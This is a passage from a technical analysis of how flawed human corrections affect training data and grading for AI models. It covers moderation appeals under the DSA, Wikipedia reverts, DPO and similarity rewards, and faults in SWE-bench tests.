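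Success rates can also change sharply for reasons the outcomes alone do not show. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the European Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites an investigation of how platforms handle reports of illegal content by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. It found that 24% of internal complaints about a negative decision succeeded in 2024, compared with 7.2% in 2025. Stricter reviewers, different rules or weaker complaints could each explain the fall.

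### Who appeals

Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, the appealed removals would not be a fair sample of all removals. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this kind of difficulty, in which past human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. In its main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges also notice things missing from the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. A model trained on released defendants may therefore underestimate the risk posed by jailed ones who look the same on paper.

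Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this by using differences between judges who receive similar cases. They start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because most of these defendants' outcomes are known. They then use the model to select which of them to jail, until the overall share of defendants jailed matches a stricter judge's, and compare the results with that judge's. Platforms have no comparable group because nobody reviews most removals a second time. A platform can create one by having experts re-examine a random sample of removals, including uncontested ones.

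Atreja and colleagues ran an experiment on r/pics, a Reddit photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members, that shows how strongly selection affects appeal statistics. Over four months in 2022, they took 880 banned users who appealed and randomly divided them into two groups. Moderators saw the first group's appeals immediately. Users in the second group first had to fill in a form about their behaviour and the community's rules, and moderators never saw the appeals of those who didn't complete it.

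| | No form | Form required |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals submitted | 11% | 10% |
| Granted, as a share of appeals that moderators saw | 11% | 32% |

Because users were chosen at random to fill in the form, the bans in the two groups should have been about equally justified. Yet among the appeals that moderators saw, the success rate was three times as high in the group that had to fill in the form. Anyone who used that rate to estimate how many bans were mistaken would have concluded that the form made moderators' original decisions worse.

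The form mostly discouraged people whose appeals were likely to fail. Users completed it for 33% of the appeals without toxic language but only 9% of the toxic ones. It may still have discouraged some people with good cases. The totals of 48 and 42 are similar, but sampling error could hide a drop of about five percentage points in the share of appeals granted. Atreja and colleagues note that people whose first language is not English might have found the form harder. If so, a dataset built from the completed appeals would contain fewer of the moderation mistakes that affect them.

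The Polish site Wykop has a much lower reversal rate. According to *BAN-PL* (Kołos, Okulska and colleagues, 2023), users report 30,000 to 60,000 items a month. Five of the site's 14 moderators judge each item independently, and the majority decides. Moderators who did not take part in the first vote re-evaluate 1% to 2% of the submissions on appeal and find 3% to 5% of those appeals valid.

That works out to between 9 and 60 successful appeals a month. Moderators find that about half of the reported items break the rules, so if all the appeals concern removals, the site reverses roughly 0.06% to 0.2% of its removals. The low figure may partly reflect careful work, because five votes protect against one person's mistake. But it does not show that 99.8% of removals were right, because moderators never re-examined the great majority of them.

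The moderators' standards also differ from other people's. Kołos and colleagues asked three of them to judge 134 posts that another Polish dataset had labelled "harmful", and the moderators considered only 40% offensive. They saw the posts without the surrounding conversation, which may have lowered the figure. Even so, Wykop's removals reflect the site's own rules, and a builder who combined them with the other dataset would mix two definitions of harm.

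### What reversals can prove

Agarwal and colleagues agree that appeals are too selective to estimate how often a platform wrongly removes posts, but they argue that successful appeals can still establish a minimum number of wrongful removals. If a platform has reversed 47,000 removals because the removals broke its own rules, it made at least 47,000 mistakes, even if many people never appealed.

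Let *R* be the number of removals that the platform reversed after an appeal and *F* the number of wrongful removals, including those that nobody contested. Some reversals do not concede an error, such as those made out of goodwill or because of new evidence. If ε is their share of all reversals, the remaining (1 − ε)*R* were wrongful removals, so:

*F* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, aims for at most 3% of the removals (30,000) to be wrong, and later reverses 47,000 of them. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. It still missed the target if some reversals were made for other reasons, as long as their share of all reversals, ε, is below about 36.2%, because more than 30,000 reversals then corrected errors.

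The platform can learn that it has missed the target before every appeal is in. If all reversals are real concessions, it misses the target when it makes the 30,001st, about 64% of the way to the eventual 47,000. A platform heading for 150,000 reversals would reach that point after about 20% of them.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- Every counted reversal must concern one of the 1,000,000 removals. If the platform counts all reversals made in March, it will include some removals from January.
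- The platform must count each reversed removal only once.
- Apart from the share ε, the second reviewer must have used the same evidence, rules and standard as the first. Agarwal and colleagues exclude platforms that restore posts whenever they are in doubt.
- The true ε must be no higher than the value assumed.
- The platform must have set the error budget for this group of removals in advance, without basing it on the results of appeals.

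The first condition is the most likely to fail. When reversals exceed the budget, Agarwal and colleagues advise first checking whether the two counts cover the same removals. Low participation, slow appeals, and reviewers who wrongly reject valid appeals do not invalidate the minimum. They all make *R* smaller, so the platform may have missed its target without the check revealing it. A platform could also avoid detection by granting fewer appeals, which would not correct any wrongful removals.

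An alarm that compares reversals with an audit instead of a target is unlikely to detect bad moderation. Suppose auditors examine a random sample and calculate, with 97.5% confidence, that at most 5% of removals are wrong, and the alarm goes off if reversals exceed 5%. As moderation gets worse, a sound audit will find more errors, so its upper limit rises too. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the other conditions hold, this alarm goes off at most 2.5% of the time, however bad moderation is. When it does go off, the likely cause is a fault in the audit or the records.

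The same reasoning applies to posts the platform should have removed. Suppose it initially removes at most 1,000,000 violating posts and removes another 140,000 posts only after users report them. If all the reported posts did violate the rules, the platform initially caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violating posts, or 87.7%. This limit is valid only if the 1,000,000 includes removals by every method the platform uses, from automated classifiers to action against whole accounts.

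These results are mathematical, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test them on real records. They also concern totals, whereas a dataset builder needs correct labels for individual posts. In the example, the conclusion about the target holds even if nearly 17,000 of the 47,000 "wrongly removed" labels are false. That conclusion gives no information about the other 953,000 removals. A builder would probably label these "correctly removed", but anywhere from none to all of them could have been mistakes.

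### Reversals under the Digital Services Act

Reversals in Europe could supply millions of labels. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems by February 2026, and the platforms had reversed 30%, or almost 50 million.

The 30% is a success rate among appeals, so it has the same weakness as the rates on Reddit. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the total combines platforms, rules and languages, so nobody can compare it with any one platform's error budget. The DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated systems, but it does not require them to set an error budget, and it does not define accuracy. A platform could report the share of decisions that it did not later overturn, and rejecting more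 appeals would then raise its reported accuracy.

The out-of-court dispute bodies review moderation decisions from outside the platform. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. In its announcement, the Commission does not specify whether the 52% includes default decisions, which a body makes in the user's favour when the platform fails to send the disputed content.

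Default decisions greatly affect the results. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the decisions that one such body, based in Dublin, made from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned by default, without seeing the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

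A builder who counted every overturned decision as a mistake would conclude that the platforms had been wrong 88% of the time. Among the decisions where reviewers saw the content, 59% were overturned. Within this group, the rate was 63% when a platform had left up reported content, 52% when it had removed content and 35% when it had suspended an account.

The suspensions show why default decisions make poor labels. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, because the platforms rarely sent the relevant content. A builder who included the defaults would label nearly all the suspensions as mistakes, even though reviewers upheld about two thirds of those they could examine. Leaving out the defaults avoids this error, but the remaining cases are not a random sample, because the platforms decided which files to send.

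User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has a similar problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reviews several bodies' reports, and two User Rights staff helped to write it. It puts the share of platforms' decisions that did not stand at User Rights at 84.4% overall and 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review. In disputes where the platform was supposed to supply the restricted content, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

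Platforms also reversed their decisions early, before User Rights had ruled, in 35.8% of its completed cases. By then the platform had received the user's explanation, so it may have been responding to new evidence. The rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. The gap may reflect how the companies handle disputes as well as how often they make mistakes.

The results also depend on who brings the disputes. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on online safety and media diversity brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed. It overturned the platform's decision in 68% of these, and in 84% of those from the Slovak group digiQ. The organisations looked for content that they thought broke the rules, partly to build evidence of wider problems. Their success rate therefore measures how well they chose their cases, and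 it can't be generalised to everything the platforms leave up.

Changes to the procedure also change which decisions people challenge. The EU originally planned for users to pay a fee and get it back if they won. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain that all eleven dispute bodies are now free to users, and argue that this encourages quantity over quality. They write from experience with an industry group that represents platforms, which have to pay the costs, and they call for empirical research. Complaints to the platforms themselves may change too. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in November to make its tool for reporting illegal content accessible within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. The logs may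 now include complaints from people who would previously have given up.

A dispute body and a platform can store opposite labels for the same post. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had acted on its more than 1,000 decisions for the three organisations. At User Rights, TikTok's handling of the content matched the body's recommendation in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's matched in about 13%. A builder who uses only Meta's records will miss most of these corrections. Appeals Centre Europe judges cases by the platform's own policies, so a disagreement is usually about how to apply the rule to the post. Neither label is automatically correct, and the builder should keep both.

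### Reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors also undo each other's decisions. Almost anyone can edit an article, and anyone who dislikes an edit can revert it by restoring an earlier version. Wikipedia keeps every version in a public record, so a program can find reverts by looking for a version identical to an older one, then label all the edits in between as reverted. Researchers have used these labels to train programs that detect vandalism, and AI developers have turned reverted edits into preference pairs.

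The method can label a good edit as bad even when the revert was justified. Consider four successive versions of an article:

| Version | What the editor did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote a sound article | Not reverted |
| 2 | Replaced a paragraph with an insult | Reverted |
| 3 | Corrected a date in another paragraph | Reverted |
| 4 | Restored version 1 to remove the insult | Not reverted |

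When an editor removes an insult by restoring an earlier version of a wiki page, any correction made after the insult also disappears and gets the same label. Editors also revert sincere contributions for lacking a source, breaking a style rule or supporting the other side in a dispute. A model trained on these labels learns to predict what editors will undo, which includes more than vandalism. It also learns to accept vandalism that nobody noticed.

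Hand-labelling can separate these cases. For *Crowdsourcing a Wikipedia Vandalism Corpus* (Potthast, 2010), paid workers judged 32,452 edits, with at least three people reviewing each one, and identified 2,391 (7.4%) as vandalism. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes a Wikipedia scoring system for which volunteers judged separately whether each edit damaged the article and whether the editor had acted in good faith. A newcomer who adds a false fact by mistake has damaged the article in good faith, but the label "reverted" doesn't distinguish that edit from vandalism. The system could still use a model trained on reverts for language editions whose volunteers had not labelled edits.

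The rate at which editors revert good-faith work has changed over time. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) judged newcomers' early contributions by hand. They found that the share of newcomers who were trying to help stayed fairly stable from the middle of the 2000s, but other editors increasingly rejected their work. A detector trained on later reverts would therefore have learned a harsher standard for newcomers than one trained on earlier reverts.

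These rejections also affect who keeps editing. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) found that reverts strongly discourage editors, especially newcomers reverted by much more experienced people. It also concluded that reverts improved Wikipedia overall, because the gain in quality outweighed the work lost when people left. But a newcomer who leaves after one unfair revert makes no later edits that could show the first judgement was mistaken.

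Once a detector is in use, its predictions can affect the labels for the next one. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied a Wikipedia tool that highlights edits with high risk scores. Highlighting an edit made other editors more likely to revert it, especially if an established editor had made it, since such an editor's mistakes might otherwise have escaped attention. Highlighting also made the reverts less likely to be undone later. It may have helped editors find edits that were bad, or it may have made them less willing to question a revert. Both kinds of revert look the same in the log, so a builder who reuses them as labels should record which edits the tool had highlighted.

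## Ways of training a model on corrections

How much harm a faulty record does depends partly on the training method, because each method uses a different part of the record. The invoice repair can serve as the record for every method. The context *x* is a bug report, "Customers can open other people's invoices", and the surrounding code. The original *y* is the old body of `get_invoice`, and the corrected version *y′* is the new one:

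```
-row = db.find(number)
-return row.as_text()
+invoice = db.find(number, owner=user)
+return invoice.as_text()
```

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. It gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in *y′* gives π(*y′* | *x*), the probability that the model π writes *y′* when it receives *x*.

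### Imitating the corrected version

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write what the person wrote. For each record, it raises

log π(*y′* | *x*)

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so every token in *y′* contributes separately. Training pushes the model towards the new variable name `invoice` as well as towards `owner=user`, although only `owner=user` closed the security hole. The original *y* does not appear in the formula, so someone building a repair tool would normally add the old code to *x* to teach the model to transform it.

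When a person changes a few words of a long draft, most of the edited version, *y′*, is still the model's own text. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) therefore trains only on the replacement, at the point where the model's reasoning went wrong. This works only if the edited words are the ones that mattered.

### Preferring the corrected version

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pair. It keeps an unchanged copy of the model from before training, π_ref, and for each record it raises

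log σ( β log [π(*y′* | *x*) / π_ref(*y′* | *x*)] − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] )

The first ratio is how many times as likely the model is to write *y′* as it was before training, and the second is the same for *y*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to π_ref. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5. Training raises σ by increasing the first ratio relative to the second.

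Misra and colleagues base their analysis of user edits on the difference between these two methods. Suppose a draft rates 3 out of 10, the user's edit raises it to 6, and a perfect version would rate 10. Training the model to imitate the edit moves it towards a 6, even if it can already write an 8. Training on the preference pair only teaches the model to favour the 6 over the 3, which is correct.

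A valid preference can still produce a bad model, because DPO rewards only the change in the probability of the correction *y′* relative to that of the original *y*. If *y′* becomes twice as likely and *y* half as likely, the difference between the two logarithms is log 2 − log ½ = log 4. If *y′* becomes half as likely and *y* one eighth as likely, the difference is log ½ − log ⅛, which is also log 4. DPO scores both outcomes equally, even though in the second the model has become less likely to write the correction.

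*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that a model can satisfy the DPO objective perfectly and still give almost no probability to any of the preferred texts it trained on. In a simplified model that ignores word order, the lost probability moves to texts made up only of the tokens that most distinguish the preferred version from the rejected one. In the invoice record, the token whose count rises most is `invoice`, the new variable name.

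Correction pairs are also difficult to train on because the two versions are usually almost identical. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in models that extract facts from text into structured records, where a right and a wrong answer may differ by a few tokens. They show that DPO spreads its training across formatting that both versions share and can lower the probability of the few correct tokens that matter. Shared tokens before the first difference cancel out exactly, but those after it do not, because the model predicts each token from everything before it.

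One method adds an imitation term for correct tokens the model is unsure about. On one extraction test, it improved the scores for labels and links by 11.59% relative to imitation alone. Its training pairs were built from experts' examples and the model's own typical mistakes, so the rejected version was always wrong, which may not be true in real correction logs.

### Learning from the size of the edit

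An edit also shows how much work the draft caused. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov et al., 2024) measures this work by the Levenshtein distance Δ(*y*, *y′*), the smallest number of tokens a person must insert, delete or replace to turn *y* into *y′*. If every name and symbol in the invoice code is one token, replacing `row` twice adds 2 and inserting `, owner=user` adds 4. The total, which the paper calls the cost *c*, is 6, and a third of it comes from the renaming.

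Gao and colleagues did not retrain their model. They had it describe the user's preferences in words and added the description to later prompts. Misra and colleagues turn the cost into a training method with two stages. First they fit a cost model *f*, which predicts how much editing a response will need, by minimising

(*f*(*x*, *y*) − *c*)²

across the log. Then the language model writes new responses *ŷ*, and reinforcement learning lowers the average of

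*f*(*x*, *ŷ*) + β log [π(*ŷ* | *x*) / π_ref(*ŷ* | *x*)]

The second term penalises the model for drifting from π_ref. Because *f* may be wrong about responses unlike those in the log, Misra and colleagues consider every cost function that fits the log about equally well and use the highest cost any of them predicts. They analysed this version but did not run it, because finding the highest cost is generally impractical.

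The corrected version affects training only through its distance from the original, so changing six tokens in a sentence has the same effect on training whether the change repairs the sentence or ruins it.

Levenshtein distance can also be a poor measure of what a user wants. In an example from *PREDICT* (2024), GPT-4o wrote three summaries of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs, two as haiku and one as a single short sentence. The first haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku. A user who wanted haiku could therefore appear to need fewer edits to a draft in the wrong form than to another haiku.

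### An assumption about how people edit

To compare the methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues need a rule for how users edit. Let *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a user who receives *y* turns it into *y′*. Let π* be the ideal model, the one with the lowest expected editing cost after the charge for drift. Their balance equation is

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π*(*y′* | *x*) / π*(*y* | *x*)

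For example, if the ideal model writes version A three times as often as version B, users who receive B must turn it into A three times as often as users who receive A turn it into B. Individual edits may make a text worse, as long as edits in the better direction are more common by exactly this ratio. Misra and colleagues also assume that a user given any draft has at least some probability γ of producing the ideal model's most likely response.

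Together, these assumptions imply that editing brings the distribution of texts closer to the ideal distribution. The distance after editing is at most 1 − γ times the distance before. If γ is 0.3, at most 70% of the distance remains.

The balance equation also justifies using DPO, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model, where the chance of preferring one option to another depends on the difference between their scores. A pair of texts can enter the log in two ways: the model wrote *y* and the user changed it to *y′*, or the model wrote *y′* and the user changed it to *y*. The probability that *y′* is the preferred text is the share of cases that arose the first way. Substituting the balance equation gives

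P(*y′* preferred to *y*) = σ( [*c*(*x*, *y*) − *c*(*x*, *y′*)] / β )

Here *c*(*x*, *y*) is the average cost of editing *y*, not the cost of a single edit. Misra and colleagues omit the division by β from their formula, but their definitions imply it.

Real correction logs don't always meet these assumptions. A programmer who doesn't know that the database library ignores an empty `owner` has almost no chance of writing the complete repair, so γ is close to zero. The ideal model is also ideal only in the sense that people edit its work very little. If users never notice a false statement, they won't edit it, and the ideal model can keep making it. Finally, the analysis assumes that π_ref wrote the original, which is true of AI drafts but not of old code written by a person.

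Under their assumptions, Misra and colleagues prove a limit on each method's error:

- With more records, imitation approaches the texts users produced, not the ideal ones. The gap that remains is small if users usually fix everything or the original model was already close to ideal.
- DPO has no permanent gap, but it needs many more records if the logged pairs do not cover the kinds of response that the trained model might write.
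- Learning from cost has no permanent gap either, and its proof does not need the balance equation. It needs more records if the cost is complicated to predict or the original model rarely wrote anything like the ideal responses.

For the part of the error that more data can remove, halving it takes about four times as many records.

The idea that a system can learn from imperfect corrections is older than language models. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems such as search engines whose users return a slightly better result. Let *U*(*x*, *y*) be the usefulness of *y* and *y*\* the best possible result. They call a correction α-informative if

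*U*(*x*, *y′*) − *U*(*x*, *y*) ≥ α [*U*(*x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*x*, *y*)]

With α = 0.1, each correction has to close only a tenth of the gap between the system's output *y* and the best result *y*\*. The algorithm shifts its weights towards the features of the corrected version *y′* and away from those of *y*. If usefulness is a weighted sum of features, the system's average shortfall from the best result shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T* over *T* corrections, even if no user ever supplies *y*\*. Corrections that close less of the gap than α requires can add a lasting error. The bound multiplies that error by 1/α, so bad corrections can do more damage when good ones make smaller improvements.

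Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether preferences inferred from people's behaviour are valid. They used records of 16 students answering questions with Google and moved the results each student had clicked to the top. Five assessors judged the relevance of the results, and by their judgements the new ranking was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. Among the queries where the ranking got better or worse, the inferred preference was therefore wrong about one time in seven.

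### Results with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation, DPO and two ways of combining them. Early combination trains one model on the sum of the two objectives, with imitation weighted by λ. Late combination trains the models separately and chooses among them during use. It favours the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, but sometimes tries the others in case the early results were misleading.

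The users in these tests were language models. The two tasks, writing summaries and emails, were adapted from Gao and colleagues. In both, the user has hidden preferences that depend on the type of document. For a Wikipedia page, for example, the user wants brief bullet points. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and Qwen3 32B edited them, producing 20,000 records for summaries and 10,000 for emails. A "strong" user edited the draft to meet every preference, while a "weak" user chose only some of them to meet each time. All the trained models then wrote 200 drafts for a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

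| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early combination | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late combination | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation fit the theory. On summaries, imitation removed almost half the editing when trained on complete edits, but almost none when trained on partial ones. On emails, DPO did equally well whether users made complete or partial edits. On summaries, however, DPO with complete edits made the model worse than no training, which the theory does not explain. The models trained with DPO or early combination also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers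 cut off the repetition before measuring how much editing the outputs needed.

Combining the methods mainly protected against bad outcomes. In its worst setting, each combination trailed the best method by about 0.16, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. The pattern was similar when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the final test.

These simulated users edited text using a written list of preferences. People also overlook errors, run out of time and change text out of habit. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

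### Rewarding similarity to the historical fix

Reinforcement learning can use the human correction as a target without requiring the model to reproduce it word for word. In SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues gave each patch *ŷ* that the model wrote the reward

*R*(*ŷ*) = −1 if the patch has the wrong format, otherwise sim(*ŷ*, *y′*)

where *y′* is the patch that programmers merged. The function sim comes from a standard Python tool for comparing sequences. It finds stretches that appear in both sequences in the same order and returns 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching elements and *T* is the combined length of the two sequences. Identical patches score 1, and patches with nothing in common score 0.

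The model wrote 16 patches for each bug report, and training compared them with each other. Patch *i* received the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes patches with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much the model can change.

Wei and colleagues also trained a version with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the human patch and 0 for any other well-formed patch. Its average reward was about zero at the end of training, because programmers can write the same repair in many ways. When all 16 patches score 0, none has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing about repair. It did learn the required format about as well as the other version, since badly formatted patches scored -1.

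With the similarity reward, a model built on Llama 3.3 70B solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2025 this was the best reported result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The score depended on sampling many patches. The model wrote 500 for each problem, and the system ran tests to choose one. With 20 patches per problem, the score was 33.6%.

In a simpler comparison, each model received the files that needed changing and had one attempt. The model trained with the similarity reward solved 34.8%, and the one trained by imitation solved 29.6%. The imitation model learned from machine-written reasoning and solutions based on the same pull requests, mixed with other training data, so the difference cannot be attributed to the training objective alone.

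In early experiments, Wei and colleagues showed the model only the files that the programmer had changed, and it learned to edit every file it saw. They corrected this by including related files that the programmer had not changed.

### When a copied flaw earns more than a repair

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage repairs that work equally well but look different. The problem is worse if the human fix is flawed. Suppose again that the shop's database library ignores an empty `owner`, which leaves the historical fix incomplete, and that the model writes two patches. Patch A copies the human approach and the flaw:

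```
row = db.find(number, owner=user)
return row.as_text()
```

Patch B checks the owner after the search and turns away visitors who have not logged in:

```
row = db.find(number)
if user is None or row.owner != user:
    raise PermissionDenied()
return row.as_text()
```

The new code in the historical fix has 18 tokens if each name and symbol counts as one. Applying 2*M*/*T* to the new code gives these rewards:

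| Patch | Tokens | Tokens matching the historical fix | Reward | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 32/36 = 0.89 | No |
| B | 29 | 14 | 28/47 = 0.60 | Yes |

If the model had written only these two patches, the mean reward would be 0.74. Patch A would have a positive advantage and Patch B a negative one, so training would make the vulnerable code more likely and the secure code less likely. The exact figures depend on how the tool splits the text and how much of the diff it compares, but Patch B's extra lines and different structure would still count against it.

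### Comparing meaning and running tests

*Nemotron-Cascade* tested whether low similarity scores are useful by training one model with the ordinary similarity reward and another with every score below 0.5 set to 0. The second model did slightly better, and the researchers concluded that textual similarity below 0.5 is an unreliable guide for training. That fits the example, since two sound repairs can easily share less than half their text.

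The evidence that the cut-off helps is weak. The cut-off raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 42.6% to 42.8% when the model received the right files, and from 41.2% to 41.6% when it received four files selected by a search. On 500 problems, these gains are one and two extra solutions.

The researchers also tried a reward based on meaning, asking another language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether the two patches were semantically similar and using the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. This solved 43.0% and 42.3% of the problems in the same two tests, and adding a cut-off at 0.5 did not consistently improve the results. Comparing meaning should help when a correct patch is written differently from a correct human fix. It offers less protection when the human fix is flawed, because Patch A, unlike Patch B, does behave like the historical fix.

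Most current systems for training software agents run tests instead of measuring similarity. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as rewarding a patch only if it passes every test, although this gives a nearly correct patch no more reward than a useless one. *SWE-Universe* (2026) applied its pass-or-fail training method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which then solved 75.3% of SWE-bench Verified. *BoostAPR* (2026) gives partial credit for the share of tests passed and deducts points for large edits, while *SWE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict test results without running the code. Tests also have flaws, but they can accept Patch B.

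Similarity to the historical fix remains the fallback training signal for security repairs that nobody can test. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* lists Big-Vul, Devign and CVEfixes among the usual datasets for this work. All three contain many wrong labels, so their historical fixes are especially doubtful targets.

### Four faults and four methods

The table rates how badly four faults in a record affect each method. The ratings follow from the formulas, not from measurements. "Not a fix" means *y* was already sound. "Over-corrected" means the person fixed a real problem but went too far, for example by deleting a whole paragraph to remove one wrong date.

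| Fault in the record | Imitation | Preference (DPO) | Edit cost | Similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a fix | Mild: *y′* is usually sound too, although the model learns to change things that needed no repair. | Severe: the model learns to avoid *y*, which was sound. | Severe: *y* gets a cost as if something had been wrong with it. | Moderate: the model earns a reward for reproducing a change that repaired nothing. |
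| Tangled | Moderate: the model learns to make the unrelated changes along with the repair. | Mild: *y′* is usually still better than *y*, but some of the training goes to the unrelated changes. | Moderate: unrelated changes raise the cost, as the renaming did in `get_invoice`. | Moderate: a patch that makes only the repair loses part of the reward. |
| Incomplete | Severe: the model learns to write the flaw that remains. | Mild: *y′* is usually still better than *y*, but the pair contains no information about the missing part. | Moderate: the cost is too low because it leaves out whatever the person missed. | Severe: a complete repair can earn less than a copy of the flawed one. |
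| Over-corrected | Severe: the model learns to go too far in the same way. | Mixed: the label is right only if *y′* is better than *y* despite the excess. | Moderate: the excess makes a nearly sound text look very deficient. | Severe: a patch that repairs only the fault earns less than one that copies the excess. |

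## Using the historical fix as the standard for grading

Many scores that AI companies publish for their coding models also depend on historical fixes. Most coding benchmarks test a model's patch with the tests that the programmer submitted with the fix, rather than comparing the two patches line by line. But the programmer wrote those tests to check one particular change, so they can fail a good patch that fixes the problem differently, or pass a bad one.

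### How a resolved issue becomes a graded task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark of this type, from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code from before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

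The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It sees neither the tests nor the gold patch. Once it has written a patch, the benchmark runs two kinds of test:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch has broken anything else.

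The model solves the task only if every test passes. About 60% of the tasks have just one fail-to-pass test, so the grade often depends heavily on what that test checks.

Suppose the online shop's programmer had submitted this test with the new `get_invoice`:

```
def test_other_customers_invoice():
    with raises(NotFound):
        get_invoice(ana, bens_invoice)
```

In the test, Ana requests Ben's invoice, and the program must return the error `NotFound` to pass. The old code fails because it returns the invoice. The human fix passes because the database library raises `NotFound` when it finds no matching invoice. Patch A, which copies the human fix, also passes, even though visitors who have not logged in can still read every invoice. Patch B keeps those visitors out but fails because it raises `PermissionDenied`, even though the required error was not named in the bug report.

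If a developer used the shop's test as a training reward, the model would learn to write Patch A and avoid Patch B, as it would with the similarity reward.

### Tests that reject sound repairs

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The test required a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a pull request discussion that the model could not read.

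OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three judging each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. Counting other problems too, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. One objection out of three was enough to discard a task, so these rates probably overstate how many were unusable. The company selected 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one.

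The screening missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks to be flawed:

| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
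| Tests too narrow: they require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the task did not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. They import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human fix introduced but the issue doesn't mention. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails before the tests start.

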